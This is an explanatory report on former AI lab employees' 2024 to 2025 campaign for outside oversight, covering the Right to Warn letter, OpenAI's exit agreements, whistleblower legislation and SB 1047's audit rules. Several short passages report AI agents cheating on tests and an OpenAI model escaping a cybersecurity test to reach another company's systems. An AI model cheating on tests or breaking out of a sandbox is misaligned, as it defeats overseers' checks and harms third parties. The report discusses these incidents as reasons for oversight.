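# Former AI lab employees' campaign for mandatory outside oversight, 2024 to 2025, and what it changed

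## Who the former employees were and what they asked for

In 2024 and 2025, former employees of OpenAI, Google, Meta and other AI companies argued publicly against letting frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, check their own safety. Their loosely organised campaign consisted of five efforts. In June 2024 a small group published an open letter to the companies. That August and September a larger group, including some of the same people, backed SB 1047, a California safety bill. Three former employees and a former OpenAI board member testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024. In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI staff asked a federal court to hear them in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The same month an overlapping group, joined by law professors and nonprofits, urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware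 to stop OpenAI's planned restructuring.

Many of these people wanted mandatory external oversight, meaning legally required checks on developers that people outside the company carry out or enforce. They have partly got it, so far only from the states. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI safety laws, and the Illinois law will require yearly independent audits from 2028. No American law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) says the question of how to protect the public has become "even more urgent". It is harder to establish how much of this change the former employees caused.

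### The people

Seven names recur.

| Name | Employer and role | Left | Efforts joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | OpenAI, member of technical staff | February 2024 | June 2024 letter; SB 1047 letters; Senate hearing; court brief |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, governance researcher | April 2024 | June 2024 letter; SB 1047 letters; court brief; letter to attorneys general |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, co-head of the "superalignment" team | May 2024 | September 2024 statement on SB 1047 |
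| Rosie Campbell | OpenAI, head of the Policy Frontiers team | Late 2024 | Court brief |
| Steven Adler | OpenAI, safety researcher | 2024 | Court brief; letter to attorneys general |
| Margaret Mitchell | Google, founder of its Ethical AI team | 2021 | Senate hearing; letter to attorneys general |
| David Evan Harris | Meta, Civic Integrity and Responsible AI teams | 2023 | Senate hearing |

Most of the OpenAI group had worked on the dangers of future AI systems. Saunders spent three years there, on the team that became superalignment, which looked for ways to control AI far more capable than people. He resigned because he thought the company was not preparing adequately for what it was trying to build, according to the introduction in Hendrix's transcript, *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2024). OpenAI dissolved the team after Leike left. Kokotajlo told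 Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that by his count only about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans at most work) remained by August 2024. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record. Campbell's team worked instead on anticipating neglected AI policy issues, according to her Roots of Progress profile, *Rosie Campbell*.

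Mitchell and Harris had different concerns from the OpenAI group. Mitchell, in her *Written Testimony* (2024), worried about biased training data, missing consent and products that companies launch before anyone has thought through who might be hurt. Harris, in *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris* (2024), wrote mainly about deepfakes, elections and the shrinking of the teams that used to police such things. Neither case depends on AGI being close. The standard objection to the OpenAI group, which Goldman attributes to AI researchers including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, is that AGI is decades away and that fear of it will produce laws that punish model developers instead of dealing with particular uses. Someone who accepts that objection could still want an outsider to check a company's training data or its tests for unfair treatment. Mitchell thought the remedies for present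 harms and for existential ones were "largely the same", which probably overstates a real overlap.

Helen Toner, the fourth Senate witness, served from 2021 until November 2023 on the nonprofit board that governed OpenAI, but was never an employee of the company. She worked at a Georgetown University research centre during that time. She could say more about the information that reached the board than about daily work on the models.

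Some signers were current employees. Of the thirteen people who signed the June 2024 letter, five still worked at a frontier developer, including four at OpenAI who signed anonymously. The September statement on SB 1047 had 113 signers according to Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* and around 120 according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Tech.co, citing the San Francisco Standard, reported that 37 of them worked for companies that opposed the bill. A later statement had much more senior signers. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 lab employees, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary.

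Former employees know things outsiders don't, but they also have interests of their own. Responding to the court brief, OpenAI pointed out that some of the twelve now worked at its competitor Anthropic. One of them, Todor Markov, told Goldman (2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*) that much of his savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose money if Musk won. These financial motives could bias the former employees for or against OpenAI, but they don't settle whether the claims are true.

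### What bound the companies in early 2024

Very little of the existing oversight was law. In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from the largest developers, including a promise to have outsiders help test their models before release. Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023) described the commitments as focused on managing AI's risks. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, developers promised to publish safety frameworks, which are written plans for assessing and limiting severe risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such plans. *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024) classed all three as "if-then commitments", meaning that if a model turns out to have a given dangerous ability, the company will apply a given safeguard. It also called them voluntary and industry-led. Each company set its own conditions and could change them.

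Toner called the existing federal reporting requirements "nascent" and wanted Congress to write them into statute. The June letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024), said AI companies had only weak obligations to share some information with governments and none to share any with civil society. The signers saw this information gap as the main cause of the problem. The companies knew what their models could do and how good their safeguards were, and outsiders mostly had to take their word for it.

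Kokotajlo had once expected voluntary promises to lead to regulation. He told Goldman that the plan, as of 2022, was to study the risks, get companies to commit to responses, and use the results as a "template for legislation and regulation". On that view, OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 was a betrayal, since the bill was the legislation the promises were supposed to lead to. Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) pressed the point in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047*, addressed to California's leaders. They wrote that developers had already largely agreed to the bill's requirements at the White House and in Seoul, and that the main difference would be having to show the public they were keeping their word.

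If the bill mostly repeated existing promises, it would change little at a company that kept them. It would help when a company under commercial pressure wanted to break a promise, so the case for a law depends on how likely that is. The former employees thought it very likely, and much of their evidence consists of occasions when, by their account, OpenAI had already broken its promises.

### Four forms of outside oversight

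"Oversight" covers arrangements that differ greatly in strength. Suppose a company plans to release a new model in three weeks. Its safety framework lists ten tests for whether the model gives dangerous help with biological weapons, and the model passes all ten. But none of the tests had an experienced biologist use the model, and such a person could get dangerous help from it.

The table runs from weakest to strongest and shows a typical version of each form. Real schemes mix them.

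| Form | Who tests or examines | Who pays | Who sees the results | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by invitation | A group the company picks | The company or the group's funders | The company, and others if the contract allows | The company |
| Audit against the company's own plan | An outside auditor the company hires | The company | The company, and anyone the law names | The company |
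| Audit by licensed auditors against a public standard | An auditor with a government licence | The company | The company and the licensing authority | The company, unless the law ties release to a pass |
| Regulator able to block release | The regulator's staff or testers it appoints | Taxpayers, or the company through fees | The regulator | The regulator |

Invited testers might well find the gap, because good testers look for things nobody wrote down. They might also miss it, because the company decides how long they have and which version of the model they see. If they do find it, the company can fix the problem or launch on schedule anyway, and a contract may keep the finding private.

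An auditor working from the company's own plan checks whether staff ran the ten tests, recorded the results honestly and got the right signatures. They did, so the company passes even though the gap remains. This kind of audit catches broken promises but not weak ones, which gives a company some reason to promise less next time.

A public standard lets someone outside the company decide what counts as adequate testing. If the standard requires expert biologists, a company that tested without them fails. Licensing the auditors matters because the company still pays them, and an auditor who flatters clients risks losing the right to practise. Toner asked for a similar system, with compulsory audits for some AI systems and a federal authority to license the auditors. Mitchell compared the idea to financial auditing, in which an outside party checks confidential material under a non-disclosure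 agreement. This answers the complaint that scrutiny would expose trade secrets.

Somebody has to write a standard for outside oversight, but Toner conceded in her testimony that there were no agreed scientific methods for comparing models' capabilities or assessing their risks. AI companies cited this to argue that regulation was premature. She replied that they kept building more powerful systems without waiting for the science. That is a good argument against doing nothing, but it doesn't produce a standard, so it makes sense that she also asked for federal funding for measurement research.

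A regulator with blocking power can hold the model back until the company closes the gap, but only if the regulator finds the gap. At the hearing, Senator Dick Durbin doubted that government could regulate the industry without a team and technology nearly as good as the companies'.

The former employees' requests fall at different points on this scale. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), Saunders wanted the law to require third-party testing before and after deployment, with the results shared. The table's top row covers the same kind of testing but leaves it to the company's discretion. He also supported an independent oversight body like the one Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed in their framework for licensing companies that develop high-risk AI. Licensing AI developers is a much stronger measure than licensing auditors. SB 1047 was much weaker than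 that framework. Four academics who supported the bill, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), called it the "bare minimum" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* and noted that it contained no licensing regime.

Only a legal requirement turns any of this into mandatory external oversight. A company can buy an audit voluntarily, and can stop buying it.

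### Two demands that are not audits

The signers of the June 2024 letter wanted the companies to let current and former staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation, and to stop using non-disparagement agreements (promises not to criticise a company) against such concerns. They did not ask for any of the four forms of oversight. Other advocates wanted whistleblower protection in law, which would bar employers from punishing or silencing workers who report specified dangers or violations.

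This kind of protection doesn't make anyone responsible for looking for problems. In the example, an engineer who noticed the missing biologist could tell an official and keep her job, but if no engineer noticed, nothing would happen. An official who hears the warning may also have no power to act on it.

Whistleblower protections and binding safety standards reinforce each other. Hilton and colleagues pointed out that ordinary whistleblower law covers illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. A binding safety standard would turn some of those risks into violations that a worker could report. Mitchell considered existing protections "virtually meaningless" because, under at-will employment, a company can fire a whistleblower and give another reason.

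Nonprofit control is a separate issue. OpenAI's nonprofit board governed its for-profit business and had a legal duty to a charitable purpose, that AGI should benefit all of humanity. *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) explained to the two attorneys general that they could enforce that duty on the public's behalf. OpenAI proposed to move control to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The signers argued that under this plan only shareholders could sue over how the directors balanced the two. The dispute was therefore about who makes the final decision inside the company and whom they answer to. An attorney general who enforces a charitable purpose provides some outside oversight, but does not test models or inspect safety plans.

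Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI researcher, signed both this appeal and the June 2024 letter, which had called "bespoke structures of corporate governance" insufficient. The two positions are compatible, since a person can consider a safeguard too weak to rely on and still object to its removal.

### Four tests of influence

A law that follows a campaign may owe it nothing. Four questions help to tell influence from mere sequence.

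1. Did the demand exist before these advocates made it?
2. Does an official document cite them?
3. Did a decision-maker change course after hearing from them?
4. Would other causes have been enough to produce the same result?

The demand for binding federal rules clearly predates the former employees' June letter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators in May 2023 that AI should be regulated. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2023) records a hearing on AI legislation that September, nine months before the letter, and Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework the same month. A narrower demand, protection for workers who report dangers that break no law, is more plausibly the former employees' own, although the letter's signers wrote that they were not the first to speak about these issues.

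A citation in an official document is strong evidence of influence, but the lack of one is only weak evidence against it, because private conversations with legislative staff do not appear in a bill analysis. What the document cites also matters. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) traces that bill from SB 1047 through the governor's veto to an expert working group. This connects SB 53 to a bill that former employees supported, but it does not show that they shaped either one.

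Judging whether the campaign changed someone's position requires knowing what they thought before. Blumenthal praised the witnesses warmly in September 2024, but he had already been proposing an oversight body for a year, so his agreement isn't evidence that they changed his mind. It is much better evidence of influence when a company drops a contract term days after former staff expose it.

The question about other causes is the hardest to answer because it depends on what would have happened without the campaign. Public anger, lobbying by other groups and accidents involving AI can all lead a legislature to act. In September 2026, the state sponsors explained their renewed alarm by pointing to AI agents that had cheated on tests and broken into real companies. Such incidents can worry legislators even if no former employee has ever written to them.

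## The "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024

### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, eighteen days before the letter appeared, the news site Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI had to choose between their shares and their freedom to criticise the company. Technology workers often accept a lower salary in return for equity, which vests (becomes theirs to keep) as they work for an agreed period. Chambord Benton-Hayes, an employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", a view Business Insider repeated.

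OpenAI's separation letter told departing staff to sign a release within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested units, according to a Vox passage that the blogger Hasnain reproduces. The exit agreement barred them from disparaging the company for life, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it, according to Vox's reporter, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. People who signed therefore couldn't explain their silence, and outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee was content or barred from criticizing the company. Kokotajlo refused to sign. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million.

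Altman apologised on X the day after the report. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have existed and that he hadn't known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Vox then published leaked company documents. Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the equity threat, and one that Altman signed was dated April 2023. His signature doesn't prove that he read the terms, but it makes his claim of ignorance harder to accept. OpenAI's never having used the power is also a weak defence, because an employee with 60 days to decide could not have known that it never would.

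OpenAI gave way on 23 May, writing to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units whether or not they had signed a non-disparagement agreement, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also said it would drop the clause from its standard exit papers and release former staff from existing promises, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to disparage the employee. Such agreements seem most likely for senior people who left after a dispute, who may also know the most.

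This reversal took six days. Kwon's remark suggests that some correction was already on the way, but the company released its former staff only after the press had the documents. The reversal is strong evidence that exposure by insiders changed the company's conduct. The open letter came out twelve days later, so it could not have caused the change.

### Who signed and what they argued

Eleven of the thirteen people who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June were current or former OpenAI employees. Five of them, all former employees, gave their names: Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The four who still worked there signed anonymously, as did two who had left, even though OpenAI had just released most former staff from their promises not to criticise it. The other two signers were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind,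 and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously been at Anthropic. Nanda was the only signer to criticise the industry under his own name while employed at a leading AI company. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The letter argued that AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and that government did not yet oversee them effectively. That left current and former employees "among the few people" who could hold the companies to account. But confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the company that might be failing to address them.

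The letter's argument applies "so long as there is no effective government oversight", so the signers were in effect proposing employees' warnings as a stopgap, not a replacement for a regulator.

Sayidali and colleagues explain the signers' complaint that ordinary whistleblower law focuses on illegal acts. The United States has no single whistleblower statute. Federal government employees can report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public without pointing to a broken law, but private-sector workers are mostly protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as fraud. Most states, though not New York, protect only reports of legal violations. The paper cites a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an employee had seen the danger beforehand and told a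 government body, it is unclear whether any law would have protected them.

The letter and the press coverage around it offered little evidence of specific wrongdoing. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo's one concrete complaint in the coverage was that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer's explanation was that agreements with OpenAI forbade the signers to say more. Dropping the non-disparagement clauses would have let them criticize the company, but confidentiality agreements would still have kept them from disclosing the facts to support that criticism.

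Microsoft later reversed its denial of the Bing complaint, according to a U.S. Senate letter (2024) that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan sent to Altman that August. By their account, Microsoft had tested the model in Bing in India in 2022, before OpenAI's safety board approved it. One incident is weak evidence about an industry, but this one fits the signers' main claim well, because the companies involved knew what had happened and the public learned of it from a former employee.

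### The four principles

The signers asked AI companies to commit to four things:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that bar criticism over risk, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested financial benefits.
2. It will provide a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former staff to take concerns about risk to its board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation with relevant expertise.
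3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can also take such concerns to the public, provided that they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risk after other processes have failed.

All four of the letter's principles are requests to companies, and none is a request for a law or an audit. The independent organisation in the second principle comes closest to outside oversight, but it would only receive reports and would have no power to demand documents or delay a release. Saunders went further three months later, when he attached the letter to Senate testimony in which he called for compulsory third-party testing.

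The fourth principle is the most contentious because it would protect people who publish a company's secrets. An AI company could object that its methods are worth billions of dollars and that rivals and hostile governments can read whatever an employee publishes. It could also object that the rule would damage safety work, which requires researchers to speak frankly about what a model can do and where its safeguards fail. If any colleague might publish those discussions, managers may let fewer people join them, so fewer people could notice a problem.

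The signers had anticipated some of this. They accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and that once a company has an adequate anonymous process for reporting concerns to its board, regulators and an independent organisation, staff should use it first. Until then, staff "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public". A company that fears leaks therefore has a good reason to create such a process.

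The reply does not settle who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. If the board considers an employee's warning and rejects it, the employee may think the process failed while the board thinks it worked. The letter names no one to resolve such a dispute. An employee who goes public would be relying on the company to agree afterwards that they were entitled to, and a company whose secret has just been disclosed may be reluctant to do so. An outside body with authority to rule on these disputes would help, but that would require a law, or at least a contract that a company could not change alone.

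### The complaint to the SEC

Meanwhile, some OpenAI whistleblowers used existing law to challenge the company's contracts. In June 2024 they filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, and on 1 July they sent a follow-up letter to its chair, Gary Gensler. Federal rules forbid companies to impede people who want to report securities violations to the SEC, so the complaint did not depend on whether OpenAI's AI was dangerous.

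The whistleblowers, whose names are not public, alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reports to the SEC and that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also alleged that the agreements were themselves confidential and that staff had to give up the payments Congress created to reward whistleblowers. Warren and Trahan quote all four allegations. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI whistleblowers file complaint with SEC on illegal NDAs* lists the statutes involved, including the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law passed after the 2008 crisis.

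OpenAI responded that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process, and that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. This response addressed the first allegation much better than the allegations about needing consent and surrendering rewards. The whistleblowers wanted OpenAI penalized regardless of any reform, as a signal to the rest of the industry. There was a precedent from 2015, when the SEC sanctioned the contractor KBR over a restrictive confidentiality statement even though KBR had agreed to correct the wording and contact employees who had signed it.

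The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said the SEC had responded to the complaint, but The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. An SEC spokesperson told Law360, for *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs*, that the agency does not comment on whether a submission exists. No enforcement action over the agreements has come to light. The complaint's visible effect was in Congress, which received a copy of the letter.

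### Questions from Congress

Three letters from members of Congress reached Altman within three weeks. The first, a U.S. Senate letter (2024) dated 22 July from Brian Schatz and four colleagues, asked twelve questions. The senators asked OpenAI to confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, and to remove any other term that could penalise critics, such as a power to exclude people from tender offers, in which staff of a private company can sell their shares. This last request was shrewd, since vested shares are of little use to someone who can't sell them. The senators also went beyond the open letter by asking whether independent experts could test OpenAI's systems before release and whether government agencies could test its next model.

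Kwon replied on 31 July that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual, according to NDTV (2024), and that it stood by its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research. He said OpenAI had consulted more than 100 outside experts about the risks of GPT-4o, the model it had released in May. The reply also described an anonymous "Integrity Line" for concerns about AI safety or breaches of law and policy, and an employee handbook that prohibited retaliation and allowed reports to any government agency.

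The next day Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who had campaigned for years against agreements that silence whistleblowers, asked OpenAI for the contracts. Grassley (2024) cited the open letter and the SEC complaint. He also asked how many employees had sought permission since 2023 to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. His staff had already requested records twice in July. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024) quoted his spokesperson as saying that OpenAI had not yet handed over the agreements. Altman wrote that day that the company wanted people to "feel comfortable" raising concerns, and that in May it had voided the non-disparagement terms and its right to cancel vested equity.

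Warren and Trahan, writing on 8 August, questioned Kwon's answers more closely than anyone else. They asked how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many had reached the board, and whether anyone had suffered for using it. They also asked which document governed if the handbook allowed something that an employment contract forbade. The handbook's promise of free reporting would give employees little protection if a signed contract overrode it. Warren and Trahan made one error, attributing the words "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" to the open letter, which does not contain them.

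In response to these letters, OpenAI gave written assurances and repeated them in public. As far as is known, it did not provide the contracts or the figures on the Integrity Line, and a request from individual members of Congress does not have the force of a subpoena.

### What the companies adopted

OpenAI met most of the signers' demand on non-disparagement, but its exception for mutual agreements fell short because the signers opposed any agreement that bars criticism over risk. They also opposed interference with "any vested economic benefit", which would seem to include blocking someone from a share sale. Altman's August statement covered the cancellation of equity but did not mention sales.

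The anonymous channel is harder to credit to the letter. OpenAI told the senators that it had introduced the Integrity Line in March 2024, three months before the letter and two months before the Vox reports. If that is right, the company had accepted part of this demand before the signers published it. But the signers also wanted anonymity that staff could verify themselves, and a route to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. OpenAI's handbook covers reports to government agencies, but its reported answers to Congress do not mention an independent organisation.

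Anthropic took up parts of the same two principles in the October 2024 version of its safety framework. It promised that non-disparagement clauses would not stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly, and that staff could anonymously report breaches of the framework to a designated company officer, though this channel was also internal. All three congressional letters went to OpenAI, so Google DeepMind and the other developers never had to answer the same questions in public.

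A culture of open criticism is much harder to check than a contract. Sayidali and colleagues describe a dispute from January 2026, when OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor colleagues deciding whether to speak up can tell who is right, and some of those colleagues will presumably keep quiet.

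OpenAI's reported assurances from 2024 do not cover the signers' last request, which was protection for people who publish confidential information after other routes fail. A company would understandably resist that request. Companies were most willing to concede what had already embarrassed them. They can also rewrite a promise in a handbook or a safety framework, so employees need a statute for protection that a company can't withdraw. California has since enacted one, though Sayidali and colleagues note that it protects safety warnings only when they concern catastrophic risks, such as more than 50 deaths or injuries.

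### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025, almost exactly a year after the Vox reports. Two Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and three Democrats, Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Schatz, joined him. The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors of any business that pays them for work. It forbids employers to dismiss, demote, threaten, blacklist or otherwise punish them for making two kinds of report.

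Workers can report an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology, or an "AI violation". An AI violation includes any breach of federal law in developing or using AI, and any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger need not be illegal, which addresses the open letter's complaint about ordinary law. Workers need only a reasonable belief that what they report fits one of these definitions. They can report to a regulator, law enforcement, the Attorney General, Congress, or someone inside the company with authority over them or over the problem.

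A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If 180 days pass without a final decision, the worker could sue in federal court and have a jury hear the case. A worker who won would get their job back with seniority intact, twice the back pay owed with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not insist on private arbitration first. The worker would have to show only that the report was a "contributing factor" in the punishment. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) regard this standard as best practice.

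The engineer in the earlier example noticed that no experienced biologist took part in her company's tests for biological weapons risk. The bill would protect her if she told a member of Congress, so long as she reasonably believed that the danger was substantial and specific and that the company had not responded appropriately. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the last condition, which has no precedent in federal whistleblower law. They object that if the company had held a meeting about the missing biologist and decided to launch anyway, its lawyers could argue that the meeting was an appropriate response and that the law therefore did not protect her.

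If the person who finds the gap works for an outside testing organisation, she is neither the AI company's employee nor its contractor, so on a plain reading the bill would not protect her from retaliation by that company. This omission becomes more serious as outside testing spreads. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They would also cover breaches of state AI laws, which is important while Congress has passed no comparable safety law. They also propose presuming retaliation when a punishment follows within 90 days of a report, unless the employer can show otherwise. That could shift the burden of proof to the company in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's dismissed executive.

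The bill would probably not have solved Kokotajlo's problem in 2024. OpenAI threatened his equity because he refused to sign an agreement, not because he had reported anything. He also wanted to warn the public, and the bill does not protect disclosures to the public or the press. Its ban on waivers would have helped people who did sign, since they could have gone to Congress despite the agreement. Gitau and colleagues propose to ban contracts that discourage reporting, to explicitly list equity among the remedies, and to protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent. The last proposal resembles the open letter's fourth principle.

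The link between the bill and the former employees is fairly well documented. *Support grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office, gives his 2024 letter to Altman as background to the bill, and that letter cites the June signers and the SEC complainants. Grassley had objected to restrictive agreements at federal agencies since at least 2014, and the OpenAI episode gave him a reason to apply the same principle to AI. The supporters his office lists are organisations, including Encode AI and the Government Accountability Project. There is no clear record of individual former employees from the 2024 campaign endorsing the bill.

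The bill has not become law. It went to the Senate's health, education and labour committee the day it was introduced, and a year later BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, still showed that referral as the last action. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also contains whistleblower protections. In August 2026 Sayidali and colleagues thought the defence bill offered the best chance of a vote. In September the National Whistleblower Center was still collecting signatures to urge Congress to act.

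## The letters supporting California's SB 1047

In August 2024 Saunders and Kokotajlo, who had signed the "Right to Warn" letter asking companies for promises, asked California's leaders for a law, SB 1047. More than a hundred current and former AI company employees did the same in September. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced the bill in February 2024, and three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

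### What the bill would have required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to developers of "covered models", whose training took both more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic) and more than $100 million worth of computing power at market prices. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million and the price of computing then halved, a model trained with that many operations would cost $50 million and fall outside the law. From 2027 a state agency could change the number of operations, but only the legislature could lower the dollar figure. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) took on a developer's duties if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

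The bill covered only "critical harm". That meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also meant harm on that scale from a model that, with little human supervision, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition included other harms of comparable severity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

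Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build a way to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol, the bill's name for a safety framework. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown. Its rules had to be precise enough for an outsider to tell whether staff had followed them. The developer had to publish the protocol, redacting only to protect public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information, and show the attorney general the full version on request. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm.

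The shutdown requirement applied only to copies of a model that the developer controlled. A company that had published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, did not need a way to shut down other people's copies.

The bill required developers to report a safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours. Examples included the theft of a model's weights and a model acting without a user's request in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The bill also required a senior executive to sign a statement of compliance each year.

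SB 1047 would have let workers report violations of its safety duties to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner. They could also have reported any AI model they had reasonable cause to think posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer had broken no law. The company would have had to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints, send monthly updates to the person who complained, and share complaints with uninvolved directors at least every quarter. The engineer who noticed that no biologist had taken part in her company's weapons tests could have told the attorney general if she had reasonable cause to think the risk was that serious. The bill also counted contractors and unpaid advisers who assessed critical risks as employees, so it would probably have protected some outside testers too.

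The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. These penalties applied only when a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A company that skipped its audit without causing such harm or posing such a threat risked a court order and legal costs, but not these penalties.

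### How the audit clause changed

When the bill reached the Assembly, outside auditing was optional. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would accredit auditors for developers that wanted them. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed making the audits compulsory. *SB 1047* (2024), the committee's analysis for a hearing on 18 June, describes the change. From 1 January 2028, a developer would need a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before it could use or release a covered model.

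An auditor could therefore have stopped a launch. The June text required tests good enough to give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm. In the example of the missing biologist, an auditor who thought ten tests without an expert did not meet that standard could have withheld the certificate until the company ran better ones.

The version of the bill sent to Newsom moved the first audits up two years, to 2026, but no longer made a model's release depend on them. It required developers to hire an outside auditor each year, who would see unredacted material, list any violations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer had to publish a redacted copy of the report. It could release a model months before the audit and, as Anthropic (2024) pointed out in a letter to Newsom on 21 August, did not have to adopt the auditor's recommendations.

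The bill still required the auditor to assess compliance with all the safety duties, including the duty to take "reasonable care", and not just with the company's own plan. An auditor could therefore have reported that testing without a biologist was inadequate, even if the company's protocol never mentioned biologists. But the first auditors would have had little guidance on what reasonable care meant, because the state's binding rules for auditors were not due until January 2027, a year after the audits were to begin.

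The certificate was probably dropped from the bill in early July. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) lists Assembly versions dated 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, says the bill already required audit reports just before the August changes.

Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists Wiener's concessions that month. He cut the Frontier Model Division from the bill and moved its main duties to an existing agency, under a board that grew from five members to nine. He also dropped the threat of perjury charges for false certifications, limited civil penalties to cases of harm or imminent danger, and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law. Courts could still issue orders against a developer, but the bill no longer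 listed deleting a model as a remedy.

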